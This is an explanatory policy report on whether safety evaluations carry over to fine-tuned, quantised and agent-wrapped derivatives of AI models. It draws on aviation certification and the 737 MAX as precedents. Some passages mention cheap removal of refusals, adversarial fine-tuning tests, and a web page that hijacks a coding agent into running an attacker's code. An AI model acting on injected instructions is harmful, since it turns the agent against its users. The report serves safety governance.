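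Even in the first case, the installing company still has to measure timing and memory use and test the whole system, because suppliers typically can't test how their software will behave alongside other programs. It also has to review the component's service record. The supplier keeps a list of everyone who uses the component, so that a problem found in one aircraft is reported to the makers of the others that use it. A supplier that wants to protect its source code may place it in escrow, provided that the authorities can still inspect it.

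Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes an early case in which a DVSI module that digitises and compresses pilots' speech won acceptance as a reusable component at level C. Collins used the module in a radio that flew on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737-800. Because the acceptance was tied to the hardware, a radio maker that moved the software to another processor would have to requalify some of it.

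When someone changes a component, the FAA expects an impact analysis that traces the change through requirements, design, code and tests. The analysis should also cover data flow between components, memory and timing, the development tools, and operating characteristics such as limits and filters. The circular gives a few numerical warning signs, including a timing margin below 10% and a change that requires redoing more than half of one type of coverage analysis.

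If the installing company makes the change without the supplier's help, it becomes responsible for meeting all the applicable objectives for the component, regardless of the size of the change. This is far stricter than the EU's one-third rule. Under the FAA's approach, the medical fine-tuner would be responsible for the whole model it releases. It could still use the base developer's evidence but would have to show which parts remained valid.

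### Old software in new aircraft

Evidence can also stop being sufficient when the software hasn't changed. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, has a section on reusing software from an earlier product. It covers modified software, as well as unmodified software that a company installs in a different aircraft, runs on different hardware or needs to raise to a higher level. For example, if level D software were installed unchanged in another aircraft, where it performed a function whose failure would be a major condition, the developer would have to produce the additional evidence that level C requires.

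A similar rule applies to whole aircraft. When a manufacturer changes a certified design, the changed-product rule in section 21.101 of the US aviation regulations requires the changed aircraft, by default, to meet the safety requirements in force on the date of the new application. The manufacturer may use older requirements if the change is not significant, if the area in question is not affected by the change, or if the newer requirements would add little safety or be impractical. A change counts as significant if the aircraft doesn't keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

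The rule separates whether an old result is still true from whether the test behind it is still good enough. A base model may have passed the best available test of cyber abilities in 2024, and a derivative with unchanged cyber abilities would pass that test too. But by 2026, evaluators may have harder tests or better ways of drawing out what a model can do, which would make the old pass weak evidence for either model.

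### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending a certificate from 1967. The new model's larger engines sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. In the first design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing's hazard assessment rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic".

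In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing expanded MCAS but left its rating at major. It extended the function to low speeds and raised its limit there to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. It also removed the requirement that the aircraft be under high g-force, so a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to trigger MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement and the false reading continued, MCAS could activate again a few seconds later.

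Because of this major rating, Boeing's process allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor and did not require a detailed failure analysis, which was mandatory only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. Under a higher rating, Boeing would have had to examine the sensor more closely. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, both after a false sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

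Investigators later found several places where a proper impact analysis would have caught the problem. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in 2019 that MCAS never moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees in Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the tests also omitted the other cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so pilots were reacting to a much simpler emergency. The rating therefore depended on an assumption about pilots that nobody had tested under the conditions of the real failure.

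The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA that described the increase in MCAS's authority. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the documents Boeing did submit contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function, and recommended that authorities evaluate changes at the level of the whole aircraft. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, the revised MCAS compared readings from two sensors and activated only once per event.

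The step that failed was already part of aviation practice. According to AFuzion's *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B Introduction*, a training company's guide, developers must feed any change to a derived requirement (a requirement engineers add during design, such as a redundancy or a sampling rate) back to the safety assessment. This feedback is meant to catch changes to details such as a limit on stabiliser movement. The rule helps only if the engineers making a change recognise that an earlier safety judgement relied on the old value. A written list of assumptions makes that much easier to see.

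### The EU's similarity test

The most detailed test for reusing an earlier assessment is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the code, and providers may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most capable models, those with systemic risk, so it would not apply to the base model or the medical model in the example.

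Signatories need not repeat parts of a model's earlier risk assessment that are "still appropriate". A stronger exemption is available for a "similarly safe or safer model". The provider claims it for one systemic risk at a time, so a model may qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. It first needs a safe reference model that meets three conditions:

1. The reference model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
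2. The provider knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the provider's own models. For anyone else's, the presumption requires access to all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights.
3. Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

The first condition allows older reference models that nobody has fully assessed. This is less worrying because the new model must not be more capable than the reference, and models from before July 2025 are far behind the frontier of late 2026. The second condition is a serious obstacle for companies that modify other people's models. Williams and colleagues observe that these companies may lack the information about the underlying model that they need to identify risks. A company that downloads the weights still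 doesn't know what was in the training data or how the developer tested the model's safeguards.

The provider then compares the new model with the reference:

1. After identifying the ways in which the risk could materialise, the provider foresees no materially different scenario for the new model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
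3. The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably produce a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The wording of the last two conditions differs between two published versions of the text. The Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the benchmarks to cover both general abilities and those specific to the risk. The PDF dated 10 July 2025 doesn't state this explicitly, but its list of differences to consider includes the model's architecture and its affordances, such as access to tools. A careful provider would follow the stricter wording of each condition.

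In both versions, the provider must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped.

A successful claim removes some duties and leaves others in place:

| Duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Waived for that risk |
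| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Waived for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Waived if the claim holds for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the model report | Waived |
| Risk identification and the provider's own evaluations | Still required |
| Model report before release | Still required, with a justification of the claim |
| Incident reporting | Still required |

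Outside evaluation is the most important of the waived duties, because without it the provider alone judges similarity. The AI Office can challenge the provider's justification, but the model may already be on the market by then. A provider can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.

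Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, is an example of how the test would apply to a large modification. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, too late for the exemption for older models, so it could serve as a reference only after a full assessment. Even then, the case for reusing that assessment would probably fail for cyberattacks, because Composer 2 scored well above Kimi K2.5 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line work, and that skill is useful to an attacker. The case might succeed for harmful manipulation if Cursor's training on code had left the model's ability to persuade unchanged.

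### What triggers a new assessment

Under the European Commission's Code, a provider has to include in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would no longer hold. These do the same job as a chip supplier's assumptions of use. If one of the conditions comes about, the provider must go through the full assessment again, though it may keep whatever is still valid. The Code's other examples of triggers are:

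- a material change in the model's abilities, behaviour or access to tools, for instance through further post-training or more computation per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- evidence that the earlier tests were unrealistic, or a material improvement in testing methods

If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. A provider's most capable models also need a new report every six months unless an exception applies. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, based on measures such as elapsed time, training compute or the number of users.

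The leading US developers began with numerical triggers in their own safety policies. These used "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the trigger at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions rely more on judgement:

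| Developer | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective compute more than doubles | A new frontier model; an update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in ability; a change in deployment, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing weights, that makes earlier reports inapplicable (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Fourfold increase, or six months of improvements | A risk report every three to six months, with added analysis if a significantly more capable model comes out in between (version 3.0, early 2026) |
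| Google DeepMind | Sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance in a later version (September 2025) |

These policies change often, so a reference to one should include its version number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, three months after version 3.1. It is organised around risk reports, with separate rules on their scope, timing and external review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 required independent review only if the model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. A minor update to a less capable model would not have required this review.

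The medical fine-tune would not have met any of the early numerical triggers, since it added very little compute. The later triggers come closer to covering it, since OpenAI's applies to the decision to allow fine-tuning. But a developer can assess that decision once without assessing each model its customers produce. These policies also don't bind a separate company that downloads open weights, so the fine-tuner in the example would need its own triggers.

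### An impact analysis of the medical model

This example assumes that the base developer published a full set of safety evidence, though it was not obliged to, and that the fine-tuner then trained all 70 billion weights on its medical text. The table sorts the base model's evidence into three groups. "Reusable" evidence is still true of the medical model. "Repeat" means that the test is still relevant but must be rerun on the medical model. "Void" means that rerunning the test would not help, because the safeguard or argument itself needs replacing.

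| Base-model evidence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the original training data and compute | Reusable | Later training can't change it; the fine-tuner adds a record of its own data |
| Memory use and speed | Reusable | The number of weights is the same, provided the hardware and number format are too |
| Prompts that got past the base model's safeguards | Reusable as test material | They are good first attempts against the new model |
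| 95% refusal rate for harmful requests | Repeat | Even brief, harmless training can weaken refusals |
| Instruction-following score | Repeat | The real medical version of Apertus lost 20 points |
| Test of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge | Repeat | Medical text may add knowledge, and weaker refusals may reveal what was already there |
| Test of cyber abilities | Repeat, in a shorter form | The new text contains little code, but weaker refusals matter here too |
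| Error rate of a filter that blocks harmful answers | Repeat | The filter may react differently to the new model's style |
| Monitor trained to read the base model's internal activity | Void | The activity it learned to read has changed, so it needs retraining |
| Conclusion that the model is safe enough as a general assistant | Void | It assumed that nobody would rely on the model for medical decisions |

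Only three of the ten items carry over, and one of those is a set of test prompts rather than a finding about safety. An engineer who changes one module of an aircraft's software can usually trace which requirements and tests involve it, and can leave most of the others alone. But full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, and nobody can reliably trace a behaviour such as refusing a request to a particular group of weights. The fine-tuner therefore has to judge what the change has affected by considering what the model might learn from the new data and what earlier experiments have shown to be fragile, which is much less certain than tracing it.

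An adapter would help only if the company switched it off for some questions. While it is active, every answer depends on both the old and the new weights, so the table stays the same. If the company switched it off for all non-medical questions, the unmodified base model would answer them, and the base developer's results would apply to those answers. The company would then have to test whatever decides which questions are medical.

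A base developer could make this analysis easier by publishing assumptions of use. It might state that its refusal results hold for English, 16-bit weights, a given set of standing instructions and a model with no further training. The medical fine-tune violates the last assumption. Under the FAA's approach, every result that depended on that assumption would lose its credit, whether or not 2 billion tokens counts as a small change.

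### Whether similarity is good enough

The main argument for similarity tests is that they save evaluators' time. Under the Code, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's edition, the chairs who led the drafting say they expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the compute threshold within a few years. If 200 models each needed outside evaluation for the Code's four specified risks, at 20 days per risk, the work would take 16,000 team-days, or about 70 specialist teams working full-time for a year. Much of that time would go to models that differ little from ones already tested, leaving less for new and more capable models.

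The strongest objection is that the Code's second condition compares abilities, while fine-tuning often changes what a model is willing to do. The published derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested tended to lose general ability, so a rule that benchmark scores must not rise would probably have stopped few of them, even though some had become less safe. The third condition covers behaviour and safeguards, but only differences that the provider knows about or has reasonable grounds to suspect, and a provider that doesn't look for changes in behaviour is less likely to know of any.

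The Code limits this problem, because the provider must still evaluate the model's behaviour itself. But the 737 MAX is a reason not to rely on that alone. Boeing's engineers had a hazard assessment, and they kept its rating after a change they had designed themselves. An outside evaluator has less of a stake in concluding that nothing important has changed.

A provider could also misuse the "negligible margin of error". On a benchmark of 300 questions where each model gets about half right, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two separately measured scores is about eight percentage points. The provider could therefore run a small benchmark, find a rise of six points and dismiss it as noise. The required safety margin should prevent this if the AI Office insists that uncertainty counts against the new model. The provider would then have to show that any rise is small, which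 is harder with a small benchmark.

Small differences can also add up across versions. If each of five successive models scores two points higher than the last, each step may look minor, but the fifth model scores ten points above the original. The Code is unclear on whether a model that skipped outside evaluation because of its similarity may serve as the reference for the next one. The aircraft rules on splitting integrity levels address a comparable problem by tying every further split to the original failure condition. The equivalent here would be to compare each version with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

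Monitoring after release can catch some of what a similarity test misses. The AI Office explained at a July 2026 meeting of the Code's signatories how data on real use can complement evaluations done before release (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026). Such monitoring works best for a company that runs its model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what most users do with it, and often doesn't know who has modified it.

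A claim that a changed model is still similar to the assessed one is easiest to defend for dangerous abilities, because the provider can compare scores directly and has some idea of what the new training data could have taught. The claim is much weaker for refusals, honesty and other behaviour that a short training run can change. A provider that wants to reuse an earlier result about behaviour should first retest the two models side by side, which costs far less than a full outside evaluation.

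## Tracing and assessing derivatives of open-weight models

The agent builder in the example could download the medical model directly from the fine-tuner, or it could find a 4-bit copy that a stranger had uploaded under a new name, with a two-line description that mentioned neither earlier company. With the copy, the builder would have to work out which model it had before it could reuse anyone's test results.

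The base developer can do little to help. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that a developer loses these options for every downloaded copy. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to make a provider recall a model from the market, but a recall would not remove the copies on other people's machines. Suppliers of reusable aircraft software keep a list of everyone who uses their component, but open-weight developers have no equivalent.

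### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were labelled for text generation, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,556,240 on 3 February, so the site grew by about 2,400 models a day between the two counts.

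Wei and colleagues searched the labels and settings that uploaders supply and found a parent for 750,495 models, or 29% of the total. After removing faulty links, they had a network of 685,139 models:

| Type | Models |
|---|---|
| Base | 61,386 |
| Fine-tuned | 243,502 |
| Adapter | 270,177 |
| Quantised | 124,908 |
| Merged | 14,455 |

(The rows add up to more than the total, presumably because some models have more than one label.)

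A small number of models attract most of the derivatives, while most models attract few or none. The largest connected group contains 43.7% of the network. It includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which began as separate families but are now linked by models with more than one parent. Qwen has over 100,000 derivatives, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), as quoted on longform.social.

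Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models and found chains of derivatives nearly 40 generations long. One of their smaller trees starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 models in five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct derivatives, 13 quantised copies and 5 fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes have derivatives of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from their base. Assessors will therefore usually assess a base model or a direct derivative, but longer chains are common enough to need a procedure.

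All these figures depend on what uploaders choose to record. On Hugging Face, the field for a model's parent is optional, and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models on the site name no parent. Those models include originals and an unknown number of derivatives.

### Derivatives inside companies

A company that adapts a model for its own use often has no reason to upload the result. A US congressional report of 20 November 2026 gives a rare view of these unpublished derivatives. The Republican chairs of two House committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation began in April and looked at where the models came from, how their makers trained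 them and how companies acquire them.

Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on US servers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Neither company had paid the models' developers or signed a commercial agreement with them. Spending figures are therefore a poor guide to how widely companies use these models, and the developers have no customer list they could use to warn companies about a fault.

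In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes models that companies have "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and built into other products, and says that tracing them is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' prediction that removing Chinese models once they become established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is across the economy. The chairmen are mainly concerned with dependence on China, but a renamed model is equally hard to trace wherever it comes from.

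### What gets lost between parent and child

Most models on Hugging Face have a model card, a page that describes what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Laufer and colleagues found that parent models' cards were, on average, about twice as long as those of their derivatives. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated", which suggests that a software tool filled them in. A derivative's card can link to its parent's, but the parent's card describes the model before anyone changed it.

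Licences can also change between parent and derivative. They differed in 15% of 320,065 pairs, usually becoming less strict. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. When a Gemma derivative has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms. The original restrictions still apply to the relabelled model, but the next company to use it may never learn about them.

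Safety information is the rarest. Han and Takahashi screened model cards and found a safety aim or measure documented for only 147 of 2,688 derivatives of four small base models (5.5%) and 324 of 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B (9.7%). The true figures could be somewhat higher, because their keyword search may have missed some cards. However, a note can count as safety documentation even if it only explains how the maker removed the model's refusals.

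### A new safety card for each derivative

Popular models have fuller documentation, though it has similar gaps. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| Feature | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 99.6% |
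| Licence | 85.0% |
| At least one safety-related keyword | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses) | 21.2% |

A card can pass the keyword test without discussing safety, because the keywords include "capabilities", "environment" and "availability". The figure for use policies leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, 19% of the sample, because Alibaba has a policy but doesn't mention it on the cards.

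Chae and colleagues found two main weaknesses in the text of the model cards. Many cards warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't explain how anyone tested it or what went wrong. Cards also rarely disclose which other models were used to generate the model's training data or grade its answers.

One proposal is a separate safety card that would name the parent model, any models that influenced the training, and the safety training methods. The card would also describe how the model responded to harmful requests, including those made through role-play and gradual escalation, and list anything left untested. For the medical version of Apertus, it would name gpt-oss-120b as the source of the training answers. Nobody could discover this by comparing the medical version's weights with those of Apertus.

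Each card would cover only one release. Under the template, anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes a model "must update or replace" the parent model's card with new evaluations. They may refer to the old card but may not copy it word for word.

An authority adopting this rule would first have to settle several details. The template recommends new tests after "any fine-tuning" in one place and requires them after "significant modifications" in another. Its list of changes that call for a new evaluation includes merging and distillation but omits quantisation, although Wei and colleagues counted nearly 125,000 quantised models. Benchmark scores are optional, so the cards for a parent model and its derivative might contain no figures to compare.

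The fine-tuner in the example could fill in most of the card from the side-by-side retest it should run anyway. A hobbyist who merges two models in a few minutes would spend far longer on the card than on the merge. Chae and colleagues anticipate the objection that mandatory disclosures cost a lot and inform few people, as with privacy notices. They reply that model card readers are technically skilled. That is a fair answer about readers, but it doesn't address the cost of writing the cards.

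### Whether a base model's evaluation transfers

Toh and Jain go further and argue that safety evaluations of a base model do not transfer to its derivatives at all. Evaluators test one set of weights, but anyone who downloads those weights can cheaply remove the safety training. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers did this to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200. A base model can therefore pass an evaluation that its derivatives would fail, and nobody has to test the derivatives before using them. Toh and Jain add that the gap between what evaluators tested and what people use widens with each generation.

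The argument is sound for refusals, which even harmless fine-tuning can weaken. But it shows only that derivatives can be less safe, not how often they are. Of the seven fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B that Han and Takahashi tested, six resisted harmful requests less well than the original instruction-tuned model, three of them by no more than two points. The seventh did better than the original by six points.

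The claim about successive generations has less support. Laufer and colleagues showed that documentation gets thinner in later generations, but Toh and Jain cite no measurements of safety across them. A later developer can also restore safeguards that an earlier one weakened.

Some evaluations of a base model do transfer to its derivatives, at least in part. Suppose evaluators remove a base model's refusals, fine-tune it on the most useful dangerous material they can obtain, and find that it still can't give working instructions for a weapon. A derivative made with less effort is then unlikely to do better. Toh and Jain want regulators to check whether safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning, and call this the test that matters for any open-weight release. Their argument is therefore best read as a reason to test base models differently. They would also restrict weights only at the frontier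 and keep them open for less capable models.

### Testing the base for changes others will make

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers acted as a malicious user, fine-tuning the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed models and other open models, and concluded that it remained below the level OpenAI's own policy treats as high risk.

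A developer does this work once, and everyone who builds on the model benefits. The difficult decision is how much effort to assume a modifier will make. If the base developer in the example used 1% of its original training compute on trial modifications, that would be 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 56,000 GPU-hours at the efficiency of the Apertus run. This is 75 times the compute of the medical fine-tune and would cover nearly anything a hobbyist might do, but not the work of a company like Cursor, which by its own account used about three times its base model's compute on Composer 2.

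The result also becomes outdated, because other people will find better training data and methods after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. A developer therefore needs a wide margin between the capability level its own testers reached and the level it considers dangerous.

### Tracing a model by its weights

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that estimates a model's ancestry without relying on what the uploader wrote. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. The tool samples weights at fixed positions in both models and calculates their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for closely related weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

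The same samples can reveal what went into a merge. If someone averaged two models, each sampled number y in the merged model is roughly a weighted average of the parents' numbers:

y ≈ a × x₁ + (1 − a) × x₂

The tool finds the best-fitting value of a across about half a million positions. Because the two shares must add up to 1, the calculation depends on the differences between the parents, which are informative even when the parents are almost identical. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones.

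In a test on 15 models with well-documented histories, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates, and it made no false matches. Checking a model with 7 billion parameters takes about two minutes. At that rate, 30 ordinary computers could check all 441,895 text-generation models on Hugging Face in about three weeks, although larger models would take longer.

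The tool would probably show the agent builder that the unlabelled 4-bit copy descends from the example's base model. It might not show whether the copy came from the fine-tuner's medical model or a close relative, because Bin Adil and Aamir treat near-equal matches within a family as ties. This distinction matters because the fine-tuner's test results apply only to the fine-tuner's model. The tool also can't detect distillation, and a determined uploader can disguise the weights.

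Lineage records are most useful when someone discovers a fault in a base model, because a hosting site could then warn the owners of its known descendants and may even have a repair to send them. Han and Takahashi, for example, extracted a pattern associated with safe behaviour from an instruction-tuned model and packaged it as a small adapter that other developers can attach to derivatives of the same base without training. The adapter raised resistance to harmful requests by 8.5 points on average in the Llama-3.2-1B family and by 5.6 points in four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, but acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 points in the Qwen derivatives. Each owner would still have to choose to install the adapter and then retest the model.

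### Checks at upload and at deployment

A hosting site could also test every model when someone uploads it. If text generators make up the same share of new uploads as they do of all models on the site, about 330 arrive each day. One automatic safety evaluation of a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. About 25 processors could keep up, even if every upload were that large and the processors ran at a tenth of their usual training speed.

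Computing costs are therefore a minor obstacle. Automatic judges make mistakes, so people would have to review disputed results. A wrong label could also damage a developer's reputation, and uploaders who disliked the checks could move to another site. Chae and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as ranking well-documented models higher and making users acknowledge the safety information before they download. None of these measures would apply to a model like Airbnb's customised Qwen if the company kept it on its own servers.

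A company that deploys a model can test the exact weights and settings its customers will use, without the original developer's cooperation. But if DoorDash retested each of its 25 Chinese model families every quarter, it would run 100 assessments a year, and other companies that use the same models would duplicate much of the work. Companies could share results for identical weights if they could confirm that the weights were identical. A developer can make this easy by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

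### The EU's open-source exemptions

The AI Act requires less of providers who release their models openly, as long as the models don't pose systemic risk. These providers don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on their models, or appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission explains that this is because publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal much about copyright compliance or training data.

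To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A provider loses the exemption if it limits the model to research, forbids redistribution or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get an extra licence. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which would probably disqualify those models. A licence may require users to credit the original developer. It may also forbid particular uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate.

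The provider also can't charge for the model. It can sell optional support, but it can't offer the model only through a website that charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Finally, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

A derivative can be harder to assess if the base model's provider is exempt from technical documentation, because that is where the provider would have recorded how it tested the model and what it found. An authority investigating the medical model might therefore find that nobody recorded the base model's test results. The published list of limitations would help a little, but it need not include measurements.

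The exemptions don't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Part of their justification is that open release already makes a model transparent. That transparency can reasonably replace some documentation, but not the safety testing and risk reduction that the Act requires for systemic-risk models. According to the Act's recitals, compliance may also be harder to ensure after an open release. A provider can improve its next version, but it can't add a new safeguard to copies that other people already hold.

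### The case against heavier duties

Companies such as NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour open weights, and the benefits they point to are substantial. With an open medical model, a hospital can keep patient records on its own computers. Developers can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect, and customers depend less on a few suppliers. Independent researchers can check safety claims. Han and Takahashi, for example, could test other people's derivatives only because the weights were available to download.

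Heavier duties could also make tracing harder. Hugging Face does not require uploaders to name a parent model, and those who expect that naming one will trigger a safety assessment have a good reason to leave the field blank. A uniform duty would fall mostly on people whose models hardly anyone uses, since only a small minority of models attract many derivatives.

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them. That conclusion is harder to defend for the most capable models of late 2026. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools. Its ability was comparable to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered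 too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

The advocates' argument is much stronger for small models and little-used derivatives. An authority could leave most of those unassessed and concentrate on models with dangerous abilities and products with many users. Airbnb, whose assistant handles tens of thousands of conversations a day, can afford a retest that a hobbyist can't.

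## Assessing an agent built on an already assessed model

The agent builder in the example uses the medical model without changing its weights, so the fine-tuner's findings about them still hold. But none of the fine-tuner's tests involved a supplier. If the model confuses milligrams with micrograms in a chat window, a nurse may notice the error, but if the model has access to an ordering system, the same mistake results in a wrong order.

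A scaffold also changes how often mistakes happen. Placing an order might take eight steps, such as reading the stock list, finding the product and choosing a pack size. If the model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and never corrects itself, about 4% of orders will contain an error. The scaffold can also feed the model text written by strangers, such as web pages and suppliers' emails, some of which may contain instructions meant to take control of the agent. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes a researcher who asked a coding agent to summarise a page and got it to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time.

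Building an agent on an existing model requires no further training, so a training-compute threshold gives the same result whether a medical model is used in a chat window or has an account at a medicine wholesaler.

### How much the scaffold changes what a model can do

By 2026, most agent evaluators accepted that the choice of scaffold affects performance, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes. They disagreed about the size of the effect, partly because few tests had isolated it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of those models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

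The largest estimates come from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for agents to fix. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at models that appear there with at least two scaffolds. The median gap was 15.6 percentage points between a model's best and worst scaffolds, and 12.0 points between the best and worst models in the same scaffold.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran the same models on the same tasks in different scaffolds and found much smaller differences in success, from 0 to 8 points. Only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. But tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

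The leaderboard probably overstates the scaffold's effect, because its entries come from different teams that put in different amounts of work. Even repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. One combination of model and scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks on three dates. Its developers had presumably improved the scaffold between submissions, so a test result applies only to the versions of the scaffold and model that were tested.

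Changing the scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, but only 0.15 on a benchmark of website tasks. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58. Even so, an agent builder whose product works through suppliers' websites should be wary of choosing a model from a ranking made with someone else's scaffold.

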